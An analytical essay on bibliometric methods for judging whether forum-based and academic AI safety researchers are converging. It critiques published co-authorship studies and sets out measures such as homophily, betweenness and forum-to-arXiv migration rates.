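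To rewire the ties, the researcher keeps each author's label and changes their partners. For example, ties A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. After many swaps, every author still has their original number of ties, but with random people. This accounts for some authors being much more active than others.

The two models can give different results. In the version of year 2 where academics have 15 ties each and forum authors have 10, shuffling would produce a crossing share of about 18%, because it spreads the authors with the most ties over both groups. Rewiring would produce about 12.8%, because those authors are still academics. The observed 12% looks like clear separation compared with the shuffled benchmark, but like almost none compared with the rewired one. The rewired benchmark is fairer here for judging whether people avoid the other group.

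But rewiring has a weakness too, because it breaks up teams. In a real co-authorship network, each paper's authors form a tight cluster, and random swaps scatter these clusters. Almost any real field will then look more fragmented than its rewired version, even if its authors don't care about groups. It would be better to swap authors between papers in the author–paper network, so that each paper keeps its number of authors and each author keeps their number of papers.

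Roytburg and Miller ran both standard models and got very different results. In their network, the 1% of authors with the most ties lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was 38.3% after rewiring and 52.9% after shuffling the labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, and the labels add only about five percentage points. That difference is statistically significant, which means chance is an unlikely explanation, but even a small difference can be significant in a large network.

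Newman also suggests estimating the error on assortativity by leaving out one tie at a time and seeing how much the result changes. This treats each tie as independent evidence. But a single paper can create dozens of ties in a co-authorship network, so the error will look too small, and it is safer to leave out one paper at a time.

### Distances and go-betweens

Counting co-authorship ties only shows who works together directly. Two groups can have few ties between them and still be close if most people have a co-author who works with the other group. The length of the shortest path between two authors measures how close they are, by counting the fewest ties that lead from one to the other. Newman found average shortest paths ranging from 4.0 ties in high-energy physics to 9.7 in computer science, although poor coverage may have inflated the computer science figure.

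Path lengths can also reflect the strength of ties. Newman sets the length of a tie to 1 divided by its weight, so people who write together often are closer. Roytburg and Miller use the same rule but also write that their ties are "inversely weighted" by the number of shared papers. Taken literally, this would put frequent collaborators further apart. The wording is probably loose, and checking their published code should settle the question.

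To compare two groups, they subtract the average distance within the groups from the average distance between them:

gap = average distance between groups − mean of the two average distances within groups

A positive gap means that people from the other group are farther away in the network than people from the same group. But the averages include only pairs connected by a path. If no path linked forum authors to academics, the distance between the groups would be undefined. A first joint paper would then create many long paths, and the gap could make the groups look far apart just as they were starting to connect. A study should therefore also report the share of pairs connected within, say, five steps.

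A corpus limited to AI safety can make people look further apart than they are. Newman traced the shortest paths between two network researchers, Duncan Watts and László Barabási, who knew each other and each other's work well. One link in those paths was a paper about spin glasses, a topic in magnetism. Forum authors and academics may have similar links through papers on physics or economics, and a corpus of safety papers would miss them.

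Betweenness centrality identifies the people on whom these paths depend. For an author *v*, it adds up the share of shortest paths that run through *v*, over all pairs of other authors *s* and *t*:

*B*(*v*) = sum of (shortest paths from *s* to *t* through *v*) / (all shortest paths from *s* to *t*)

If a pair has two shortest paths and one runs through *v*, that pair adds one half. To study merging, it makes sense to count only pairs with one forum author and one academic. For example, if a student is the only link between ten forum authors and ten academics, all 100 pairs depend on that student. If the student changes fields and drops out of the data, the two groups are disconnected.

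Heavy dependence on a few people seems to be normal in co-authorship networks, so it isn't enough to show that a field is splitting. In Newman's network of physicists, which was not about to split, an average of 64% of a person's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator, and another 17% ran through the next one. A study of forums and academia should therefore check whether the links between the groups are more concentrated than the links inside them. A high score is also weak evidence of what someone does, because it can come from a single old paper with authors from both groups.

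### One paper with 60 authors

The largest connected component is the biggest set of authors in which a chain of co-authors connects every pair. It is popular because it produces a simple and often impressive percentage, but it is also the most easily distorted measure.

A hypothetical network has 600 authors in 60 teams of ten, with forum authors in half of the teams and academics in the other half. Each team has written one paper, and nobody has worked with another team, so the largest component contains 10 authors. Then one person from each team signs a joint paper, such as a long research agenda. This adds 1,770 ties, one for each pair of signers, and the largest component now contains all 600 authors, although 540 of them have the same collaborators as before.

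| | Before | After, every tie counts as 1 | After, 1/√(*n* − 1) | After, 1/(*n* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the largest component | 1.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of ties that cross | 0% | 20% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Assortativity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Weighting reduces the distortion in the crossing share and assortativity, though the square root leaves much of it in place. It does not affect the connected component, which depends only on whether a tie exists. Researchers can check for the remaining distortion by removing the largest papers and recalculating the measures. In this example, the network would split back into 60 pieces. If the two groups had integrated, many smaller papers would still connect them.

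Long author lists have affected co-authorship networks in physics on a much larger scale. Newman found that high-energy physicists had an average of 173 collaborators in five years, and doubted that anyone could know so many colleagues well. A paper with 1,000 authors creates 499,500 ties. Vasques Filho and O'Neale report that the average number of authors per paper in American Physical Society journals rose from 2.9 around 1990 to 7.2 by the end of 2015. The co-authorship network became much denser during this period, but the underlying author–paper network did not. Computer science preprints showed no such effect up to 2015. AI safety may be more susceptible, since the 200 papers in *What holds AI safety together* have 1,815 different authors, more than nine per paper.

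### How collaboration networks change when a field forms

If the largest component contains 90% of authors, we need to compare that figure with other fields to interpret it. In established sciences, the largest component usually contains most authors. It held between 80% and 93% of authors in most of Newman's networks, with lower figures of 71% for high-energy theory and 57% for computer science, where the databases may have been incomplete.

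Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight fields, including string theory, quantum computing and research on prions (the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease). Successful fields began as small, separate clusters of collaborators. As the fields matured, these clusters joined into one giant component that held most of each field's authors.

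Their earlier project report, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, describes a second change. As fields grew, the average author gained more ties, according to the rule:

number of ties = *A* × (number of authors)^α

If α is 1, ties and authors grow at the same rate. If it is above 1, the network gets more tightly connected as it grows. String theory had an α of 1.36, so ties per author rose by about 28% every time the number of authors doubled. Quantum computing had 1.21 and prion research 1.12. The diameter of each network, which is the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of connected authors, grew quickly at first and then settled at around 12 to 14 steps.

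Cold fusion is the exception. It had 871 publications and 1,637 authors, but its α was 0.99 and its clusters never joined up. The field had no experimental result that everyone could build on. Quantum computing also did not become more connected until 1994–95, when its researchers began to share a conceptual framework. This suggests that people start to collaborate widely once they agree on ideas and methods. If so, continued disagreement about what counts as good evidence could keep forum and academic researchers apart even while both groups grow.

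Another explanation in the report is that postdoctoral researchers tie distant groups together, because they move to a new institution every few years and take their collaborations with them. Fellowships such as MATS could do the same in AI safety.

A giant component is probably necessary for a unified field, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The studies treat each field as one population rather than two communities, so a giant component could form inside academia while forum authors remained on the edge of the network. Bettencourt and Kaiser also point out that very large collections, such as all US patents, go through a similar change without being a single field.

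There is also no fixed number of authors at which the change should happen. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) extended the work to nine fields and put the turning point at 171 authors for quantum computing, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science. At that point, the average author had about 1.7 to 4 ties, depending on the field. This range can't serve directly as a threshold for AI safety, because a single five-author paper gives each of its authors four ties.

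Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the pattern on 50 computer-identified topics in 189,000 physics preprints. Of these, 22 formed a densely connected giant component, 17 formed a large component held together by thin chains of teams, and 9 showed little sign of a large component. Some of the disconnected topics were well-established research areas. In a database with better coverage of experimental work, ten experimental topics turned out to have large components after all. A corpus that leaves out most forum posts could make AI safety look fragmented for the same reason.

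The evidence is mixed on whether a giant component needs a special explanation. Citron and Way picked thousands of physics papers at random and got networks that looked very different from those of real topics. But in *Gender and collaboration patterns in a temporal scientific authorship network*, a null model produced a giant component roughly as large as the one in the INFORMS author network. That network was cumulative, so ties were never removed and the authors already in it could only become more connected.

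Citron and Way also tried removing ties between people who did not write together again within two or five years. Some giant components then grew much more slowly, and one began to break up. The quantum computing component barely changed with the five-year limit, because its researchers kept writing together. The same test would be useful for forum and academic researchers, since two teams connected in 2026 only by a joint paper from 2018 probably aren't collaborating any more.

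## What co-authorship studies of AI safety have found

No published study appears to report how often forum and academic researchers write papers together. The nearest studies measure other divides. Roytburg and Miller count collaborations between safety and ethics researchers. *What holds AI safety together* looks at universities, companies and non-profits within AI safety, and Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) compare universities with companies across AI research as a whole. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also compare safety with ethics, but they analyse the text of papers, not co-authorship.

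These results can't replace the missing number, but a study of forums and academia would have to make similar choices about labels and benchmarks, and those choices greatly affect the published figures.

### Safety and ethics researchers at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller started with the 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing, and three specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms left fewer than 12,000 papers. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 6,442. They released a preprint in December 2025 and published the final version in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference.

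In a hand check of 120 decisions, the language model agreed well with two human annotators, scoring 0.91 and 0.94. The keyword search was weaker, finding 80% of a set of known ethics papers. That figure is probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

The keywords also determine which group a paper or author belongs to. A paper that matches only safety terms is "pure safety", one that matches only ethics terms is "pure ethics", and any other paper is "mixed". Authors get labels the same way, based on all their papers together. The safety list includes "explainability", "out-of-distribution" and even "validation", while the ethics list includes "hate speech", "misinformation" and "copyright". A computational linguist who studies bias in hate speech detectors could therefore count as an ethics researcher without having any view on the dispute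 between safety and ethics.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The co-authorship network contains only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller left out the rest because the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. This is reasonable, but it removes about 16,000 people, including most newcomers, whose co-authorships might be the first sign that two communities were starting to merge.

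By the study's own keywords, 51% of the remaining authors are mixed, meaning they have worked on both subjects. If authors chose their papers at random from this corpus, about 59% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and the share would be higher for those with more papers. So repeat authors do specialise to some extent.

### What the 83.1% counts

The main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship ties connect researchers in the same field, a measure of homophily. The share is 73.5% among ties that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% among ties that involve an ethics researcher.

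The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a tie between the fields lowers both groups' percentages but counts only once in the total. If there were 100 such ties, for example, safety researchers would need about 277 ties with each other to reach 73.5%, and ethics researchers would need about 214 to reach 68.2%. Overall, 491 of 591 ties would then be within a field, which is 83.1%.

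The three percentages are therefore exactly consistent with each other if the calculation included only two kinds of author. The same arithmetic reproduces Roytburg and Miller's later figures, for networks without the best-connected authors, to within a tenth of a percentage point. So the calculation must either leave out the mixed authors, who make up half the network, or count each of them as one of the two kinds.

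Under Roytburg and Miller's own definitions, the 83.1% can't leave out mixed authors, although their description of it as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" seems to suggest that it does. A pure safety author has never written a paper that matches an ethics term, and a pure ethics author has never written one that matches a safety term. Any paper they wrote together would make at least one of them mixed, so homophily among pure authors would have to be 100%.

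The calculation probably used looser labels than the ones in the paper, for example by assigning each author to the field with more of their keyword matches. Roytburg and Miller released their code and filtered data with the final version, so other researchers can check this.

Whichever labels the study used, its 83.1% homophily is far above chance. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors chose partners at random, homophily would be about 50.5%. Working backwards from the published percentages, without the author counts, gives almost the same benchmark, 50.6%. With either benchmark, assortativity is about 0.66.

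However, random pairing is too low a benchmark when authors' labels come from the papers themselves. In a hypothetical field, every author writes three papers, nobody writes with the same person twice, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each author's label is the subject of most of their papers. Even if authors ignored these labels when choosing co-authors, 62.5% of ties would join people with the same label, because the shared paper counts towards both labels. People who share several papers would match even more often.

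Roytburg and Miller report that their homophily figures are statistically significant when tested against both shuffled labels and rewired ties. Neither test removes this effect, because both break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it. A fairer method would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together. In the coin-toss field, this would bring homophily back to 50%.

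A study of forums and academia would mostly avoid the problem if it labelled authors by their first public research, which doesn't depend on their later co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, in which two papers are tied if they share an author. Homophily is lower in this network, at 71.2% overall and 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the ties that involve a safety paper lead to an ethics paper. Only the mixed authors, who have written both kinds of paper, can create such ties. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the literature is better integrated than the people who write it. The result could also mean that many individuals work on both subjects, which is harder to reconcile with two isolated communities.

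### Brokers and distances

Roytburg and Miller argue that a few brokers hold the two fields together. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but that is only about five points more than with random labels. For the top 5%, the difference is even smaller.

| Best-connected authors removed | Share of paths through the top 5% | With shuffled labels | With rewired ties |
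|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, but the 88.1% in their results is for the top 5% of authors, who would number about 228. Almost any way of splitting this network into two groups would leave the connections between them dependent on the same 228 people, so we can learn little from the figure about safety and ethics in particular.

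They also describe the connections as extremely fragile, because the share of paths running through the top 1% of authors drops to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But it drops to zero in both null models too. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so they were probably among the 100 removed. This share is also an odd measure of fragility because it doesn't show whether the two groups are still connected. A better measure would be the number of pairs of safety and ethics researchers who still have a path between them after each removal.

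Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of brokers. Removing the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, raises homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of ties between the fields falls from 16.9% to 9.3%. Well-connected authors account for many of these ties, but they also tend to have more papers and so more chances to work on both subjects, which would be true in almost any field.

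The distances show some separation, but less than the headline comparison suggests. The next table gives the share of pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise the result at five steps, where 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% in networks with random labels. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so by this benchmark ethics researchers would count as separated from one another. An ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher. The average within the two groups, 19.3%, is also below 21.5%.

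The benchmark is probably too high because the shuffling also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more connections. If the shuffling had moved labels only among pure authors, the benchmark would be the average over all their pairs, or about 18.6% with the published group sizes, and the gap would be less than two percentage points instead of almost five. At seven steps, safety–ethics pairs are only one point below the within-group average, and that difference is not statistically significant.

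The study shows that repeat authors at these conferences tend to collaborate within their own subject. It gives much weaker evidence that safety and ethics researchers are far apart in the wider network.

The study reveals even less about forums and academia, because both of its groups consist of people who publish at conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because preprints are not peer reviewed and partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. They didn't collect forum posts either, so a forum author who writes only posts and preprints is missing from their data. A forum author who publishes at NeurIPS is included in the safety group, alongside university researchers.

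The 83.1% could therefore rise *because* forum and academic researchers were merging. If a LessWrong regular and a professor write a paper on interpretability together, their collaboration counts as a tie within safety. More papers like that would raise homophily and make safety look more insular, even though they would be evidence of merging.

The study also combines all its years into one network, so it can't show whether safety and ethics are moving closer together. There is enough data to try a year-by-year comparison, since the number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The released dataset could also help test whether forum-based and academic safety research are merging. Someone could check which of the 4,564 repeat authors began on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, relabel them, and recalculate the measures for each year.

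### Two hundred papers from the safety canon

*What holds AI safety together* drew more on the forums, at least in how the students found their papers. They wanted to capture what people in the field consider its canon. They started with landmark papers and looked for more on X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar, where they searched for prominent researchers. They then compared their list with LessWrong's selection of its best AI safety posts, recommended readings from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard and the references in Dan Hendrycks's textbook. They ended up with 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

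More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, although academic and company authors form distinct clusters within it. Authors who list different affiliations on different papers make up less than 10% of the network but more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality. Most of them moved between sectors mid-career, rather than from graduate school to a first job in industry.

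The students conclude that AI safety looks more like a "trading zone" than a unified field, with different kinds of institutions exchanging knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their autonomy.

The single component in the co-authorship network is weak evidence that the field is connected, because the method of collecting papers would probably produce one large component even if most of the field were fragmented. Searching for a prominent researcher's other work adds papers that already share an author with the corpus, and papers with long author lists connect many people at once.

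The number of papers each author has written also partly explains the finding about authors with several affiliations. If someone has written only one paper in the corpus, all their co-authors are already linked to each other, so no shortest path needs to go through that person and their betweenness is zero. They also can't list different affiliations on different papers. Someone needs at least two papers to have either a positive betweenness or several affiliations, so the two will tend to occur together even if changing jobs has no effect on collaboration.

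The published figures suggest that many authors have only one paper. Authors who changed affiliation make up less than 10% of the 1,815 people in the network, or at most 181. If they make up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, that group has at most about 300 members, or a sixth of the network instead of the expected quarter. This can happen if more than three quarters of authors have a betweenness of zero, because the 75th percentile is then also zero and only authors with some betweenness are above it. It would be more informative to compare authors who changed affiliation with authors who wrote as many papers but stayed where they were.

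If people who changed jobs hold the network together, its connections don't show that the sectors work together closely. Someone who wrote with colleagues at Berkeley in 2018 and with colleagues at Anthropic in 2024 connects the two groups, even if nobody at Berkeley has ever worked with anybody at Anthropic. The network covers eleven years, and the students don't report whether such ties are still active.

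They also built a network of institutions, 95.6% of which belong to one connected component. Elite universities rank highest on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners also score highly. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers but rank much lower, which the students interpret as insularity. Assortativity, apparently by type of institution, is only 0.087, so institutions seem to work with other types almost as often as they would by chance.

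However, this network records only collaborations between institutions, so a paper by ten Anthropic employees adds no ties to it. The low assortativity therefore means that when institutions work with outsiders, the type of outside institution matters little. The network leaves out work done within a single company, which could explain why the sectors form separate clusters in the author network but hardly any in this one.

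The weights matter too. If *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another write a paper together, the tie between the institutions has a weight of:

ln(1 + *a* × *b*)

For a ten-author paper from two institutions, this gives a weight of 3.3 if each has five authors and 2.3 if the split is nine to one. But a paper by ten authors from ten different institutions creates 45 ties with a total weight of about 31. A few position papers with authors from many institutions could therefore strongly affect which institutions look central and how well the types appear to mix.

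The trading zone may still be a good description of the field, but co-authorship data can't show whether institutions exchange money, computing power or legitimacy. Most sciences probably have clusters of colleagues with some links between them, so we can't tell whether AI safety is unusual without comparing it to another field.

The study also has no label for forum authors, so those who work at universities count as academics. Since the students found papers partly through the forums, the academics in their corpus are probably those whose work forum readers already know. Close links between sectors are therefore unsurprising. If this corpus had still split into two parts, that would have been much stronger evidence of separation than the close links are of merging.

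### The comments on the 200-paper study

The students asked readers to check their dataset, and several commenters thought 200 papers were too few. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, asked whether the students had included the roughly 185 papers that MATS had contributed to, and work from other programmes such as SPAR, Apart and PIBBSS. He guessed that these programmes' own lists would supply 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the dataset. Kidd has an interest in MATS papers being visible, but the lists are public and easy to check.

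Another commenter suggested using a much larger corpus, with a lower bar for quality and relevance, to see how much the results changed. The students agreed that this was an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had considered setting numerical criteria from the start, but worried that keywords would distort the results in such a fragmented field. Roytburg and Miller's experience suggests the concern was reasonable.

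A third commenter objected that the corpus reflects what LessWrong and a few teachers treat as canon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, and even the relevant ones would form a very different population. Anna Thieser, one of the students, answered that "Every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which people or institutions would balance it. That is a fair description of such samples, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring how separate two groups are. Adding a few more well-known institutions would still leave out people nobody in the discussion has heard of.

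The same commenter also suggested analysing citations. Thieser replied that they had seriously considered it but could not find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. A citation can also be praise or criticism, while co-authorship publicly shows that people worked together.

Another reader wanted the same maps for AI capabilities research. Thieser said the students wanted a comparison and had originally considered another area of computer science or a technology with strong industry ties, such as blockchain mechanism design. Thieser thought capabilities research would make a richer story but a less independent test of whether AI safety is unusual. A field without an influential forum might be the most useful comparison for studying whether forum-based and academic research are merging.

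### Fellowship papers and university affiliations

Kidd also commented on a problem that affects almost any study of this kind. Fellowship programmes draw mentors from companies and universities, and many fellows are students who may list their university on the paper. A study that relies on these affiliations can credit a university with work it did not organise or supervise. Kidd suggested this might help explain why universities look so central in the students' network.

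Suppose two doctoral students from different universities join a fellowship and write a paper with a mentor who works at an AI company. The number of ties between institutions then depends on how the study treats the fellowship.

| Institutions that the study records | Ties between institutions | Ties that involve a university |
|---|---|---|
| Those where the authors study or work | 3 | 3 |
| The fellowship and the mentor's company | 1 | 0 |
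| All of them | 6 | 5 |

The paper looks like a collaboration between two universities and a company under the first rule, but like one with no university involved under the second. Many such papers could change whether universities or non-profits seem to connect the field.

Each rule has some justification. The students do belong to their universities, which trained them and may pay them. But their professors might know nothing about the project, and the students might have found it through a forum. If all three authors started by posting on LessWrong, the paper is a collaboration among forum authors, whatever affiliations it lists. Counting it as a link with academia would make the two communities look more integrated than they are.

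A study that records every fellowship paper under the fellowship makes the opposite error when the mentor is a professor. The project may have brought a forum author into a university research group, and the study would not show this.

In their reply, the students accepted that fellowships create an ambiguity. They promised to check how common it was and to look for a way to show how many authors with several affiliations are mentors or are otherwise connected to a fellowship. This could change their main finding, that people with several affiliations hold the network together. A fellow who lists a university on one paper and a company or fellowship on the next counts as one of these people, but the real link might be the fellowship.

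A new study could record both the listed affiliations and any fellowship in the acknowledgements, then calculate its results using each. It could also follow fellows after the programme. If they return to their universities and write safety papers with supervisors and colleagues who have no connection to the forums, the fellowship has led to collaboration with academia. If they keep writing only with other fellows and their mentors, a university affiliation on the paper is much weaker evidence of such collaboration.

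### Universities and companies over time

Neither of these studies measures change from year to year. Maganur and Kejriwal measure it for universities and companies, but they cover AI research as a whole and don't separate out safety. They collected about 127,000 preprints from 2021 to 2025 in arXiv's AI category and had a language model label each one as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. In a hand check of 100 papers, the labels were 93% accurate.

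Papers with more authors are more likely to include people from both sectors by chance, so Maganur and Kejriwal adjust for team size. If a share *a* of all authors are academics and the rest work at companies, the chance that a paper with *k* randomly chosen authors is mixed is:

1 − *a*^*k* − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If 70% of authors are academics and co-authors are chosen at random, a paper with two authors has a 42% chance of being mixed and a paper with six has an 88% chance. Dividing the actual share of mixed papers by the expected share gives an index, where 1 means random mixing.

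The index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37 and showed no sustained rise, while the number of papers labelled mixed almost tripled, from 2,528 in 2021 to 7,441 in 2025. This pattern is consistent with parallel growth. Human–computer interaction was an exception: its index showed a small but statistically significant rise from an even lower starting level.

The level of the index is less reliable than its trend. The labels were unknown for 37% of the papers in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 unknown papers from each year by hand and used the results to reassign the rest, which raised the usual range to 0.33–0.47. They also assume that half of the authors on every mixed paper work at companies. Judging by their paper counts and average team sizes, about three fifths of the company authors in their benchmark come from this assumption. If most mixed papers have only one or two company authors,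 the expected share is too high and the index is too low.

The same index would suit a study of forum and academic authors. Many forum posts have a single author, and the formula gives these no chance of being mixed. They would still change the index because their authors count towards *a*, so it would be safer to calculate *a* only from works with at least two authors. A low value would also be more informative than it is for universities and companies. People mostly write with colleagues at the same workplace, so an index comparing types of workplace will probably be well below 1. Forum and academic authors often work in the same places, so workplaces alone would not explain a low value.

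## From forum posts to arXiv preprints

Forum authors can start writing for academic readers without gaining an academic co-author. This change would show in their publication lists but not in a co-authorship network. The easiest first step is usually a preprint on arXiv. Comparing the number of forum posts with the number of preprints doesn't reliably measure this movement, because either total can rise or fall without any author moving from forums to arXiv.

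### Following the same authors

Suppose a field has 100 forum authors, 20 of whom also write preprints. Then 50 newcomers join who write only preprints.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 100 | 150 |
| Authors who write preprints | 20 | 70 |
| Share of authors who write preprints | 20% | 47% |
| Original forum authors who write preprints | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The share of authors who write preprints more than doubles, although none of the original authors has changed their habits.

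*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, newcomers would fill almost two thirds of the 2025 jobs. If many of them came from universities, the number of safety preprints would rise even if no forum author wrote one.

The migration rate avoids this problem by following a fixed group of forum authors:

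migration rate = (authors in the group who publish a preprint within *k* years of their first post) / (all authors in the group)

The group should contain only people whose first public research was a forum post. In the example, none of the 80 forum authors who had no preprints at the start wrote one, so the migration rate is zero. The same formula works for conference papers and journal articles.

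The time limit matters because people who started posting earlier have had longer to write a preprint. Suppose 100 people start posting at the beginning of 2022 and another 100 at the beginning of 2025, and ten people from each group write their first preprint every year. By the end of 2026, 50 of the first group have written one but only 20 of the second. Without a time limit, forum authors would seem to be losing interest in arXiv. With a two-year limit, the rate is 20% for both groups.

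Groups this small also produce noisy results. If 20 of 100 authors migrate in one group and 28 of 100 in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. The Alignment Forum has so few members that a study would probably need to include LessWrong authors or combine several years.

Failed matches between forum accounts and paper authors lower the measured rate, because an unmatched forum author is counted as someone who never wrote a preprint. If a study found only 62.3% of the true matches, as the Twitter study did, a real rate of 30% would be measured as about 19%.

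Recording whether people keep posting after their first preprint would also help to separate those who connect the two audiences from those who have switched from one to the other. The reverse rate, the share of academics who start posting within a few years of their first paper, would help to distinguish merging from absorption. No published study appears to have calculated either rate for AI safety.

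### Both platforms in 2022

The closest evidence is a historical snapshot by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022). In *Understanding AI alignment research*, they compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, collected on 21 March 2022, with 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They compiled the papers by extending a 2020 bibliography by hand, using two other reading lists, a newsletter and papers they found themselves. They also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts but used them only as a baseline, so their forum results cover only the Alignment Forum.

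Output grew from fewer than 20 items a year around 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Most authors had written fewer than five items. Of the six who had written more than 60, five were mainly forum authors and the other was Sergey Levine, a robotics professor at Berkeley.

Teams were much smaller on the forum than on arXiv. A typical post had one author, and nearly all the rest had fewer than five, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the forum's emphasis on speed discourages large collaborations, or that papers list people who did little of the work. They add that some posts may omit co-authors, because not every user could add them until 2019 and many people may not have known how even in 2022. An increase in forum team size after 2019 may therefore reflect wider access to the co-author feature rather than more collaboration.

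Kirchner and colleagues compared the topics of the texts using SPECTER, a language model that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar topics get similar numbers. For posts, they used the first two to five paragraphs in place of the abstract. They then used a second program, UMAP, to turn these lists into a two-dimensional map.

Posts and papers tended to occupy different regions of the map, but there was no clear border between them. This is some evidence that the two groups worked on related problems, but only weak evidence that they were in contact, because people who have never heard of each other can write about the same subject. The map could also exaggerate the distance between posts and papers. SPECTER was trained on scientific papers and their citations, so it may separate a chatty post from a formal paper even when both make the same point.

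A map also gives only a visual impression. A better measure would be the average share of arXiv papers among the ten texts most similar to each post, based on the original 768 numbers. If the platform made no difference, this share would be about 25%, since 707 of the 2,845 texts are papers. Repeating this for each year, with that year's mix of posts and papers, would show whether the subjects were converging.

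### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

Kirchner and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the texts into five clusters, based only on their titles and opening text. They chose the number of clusters themselves and admit that this choice was partly subjective. They then looked at each cluster's most prolific authors and most common words to name it.

| Cluster | Items | Mostly published on | Most prolific authors (items) |
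|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment: systems that act in an environment and usually learn from rewards | 567 | arXiv | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) |
| Tool alignment: systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) |
| Alignment foundations: formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Alignment Forum | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) |
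| Value alignment: working out human preferences and stopping AI from acting against them | 670 | Alignment Forum | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) |
| AI governance: politics, economics, military uses and ethics | 383 | Alignment Forum | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the main count of posts and papers, so the sizes are best treated as approximate.

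In the tool alignment cluster, research on language models already had prominent authors from both academia and the forum by 2022. Steinhardt and Hendrycks came from academic machine learning, while Hubinger and Christiano, who was fourth with 13 items, were well known on the forum. Berkeley professors dominated agent alignment, and forum regulars dominated foundations.

Foundations work was also concentrated among a few people. Its five most prolific authors wrote up to 444 of the 988 items (45%), depending on how often they wrote together. The top five in tool alignment wrote at most 13% of that cluster. If the five foundations authors had put all their posts on arXiv, the number of theoretical preprints would have risen sharply, even though only five people had migrated. This is another reason to count authors as well as output.

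A shift in the mix of topics can also look like migration to arXiv. Suppose people put 10% of theoretical work and 60% of applied work on arXiv. If applied work grows from half of the field to 80%, the share on arXiv rises from 35% to 50%, even though theorists and applied researchers behave as before. It would make sense to calculate separate migration rates for theoretical and applied work.

### The missing papers after 2019

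In the first version of the data, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019, while the number of Alignment Forum posts kept rising. Taken at face value, this would mean that alignment researchers were moving from academic publishing to the forum.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected a problem with their own data collection. They had started from a 2020 bibliography, and their additions by hand had missed many newer papers. The forum data had no such gap, because a program had downloaded every post.

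To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. They used 80% of these papers for training and the rest for testing. The classifier scored an AUC of 0.75, which means it gives a random alignment paper a higher score than a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then ran the classifier on every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence, and kept those that scored above 75%. The fall disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

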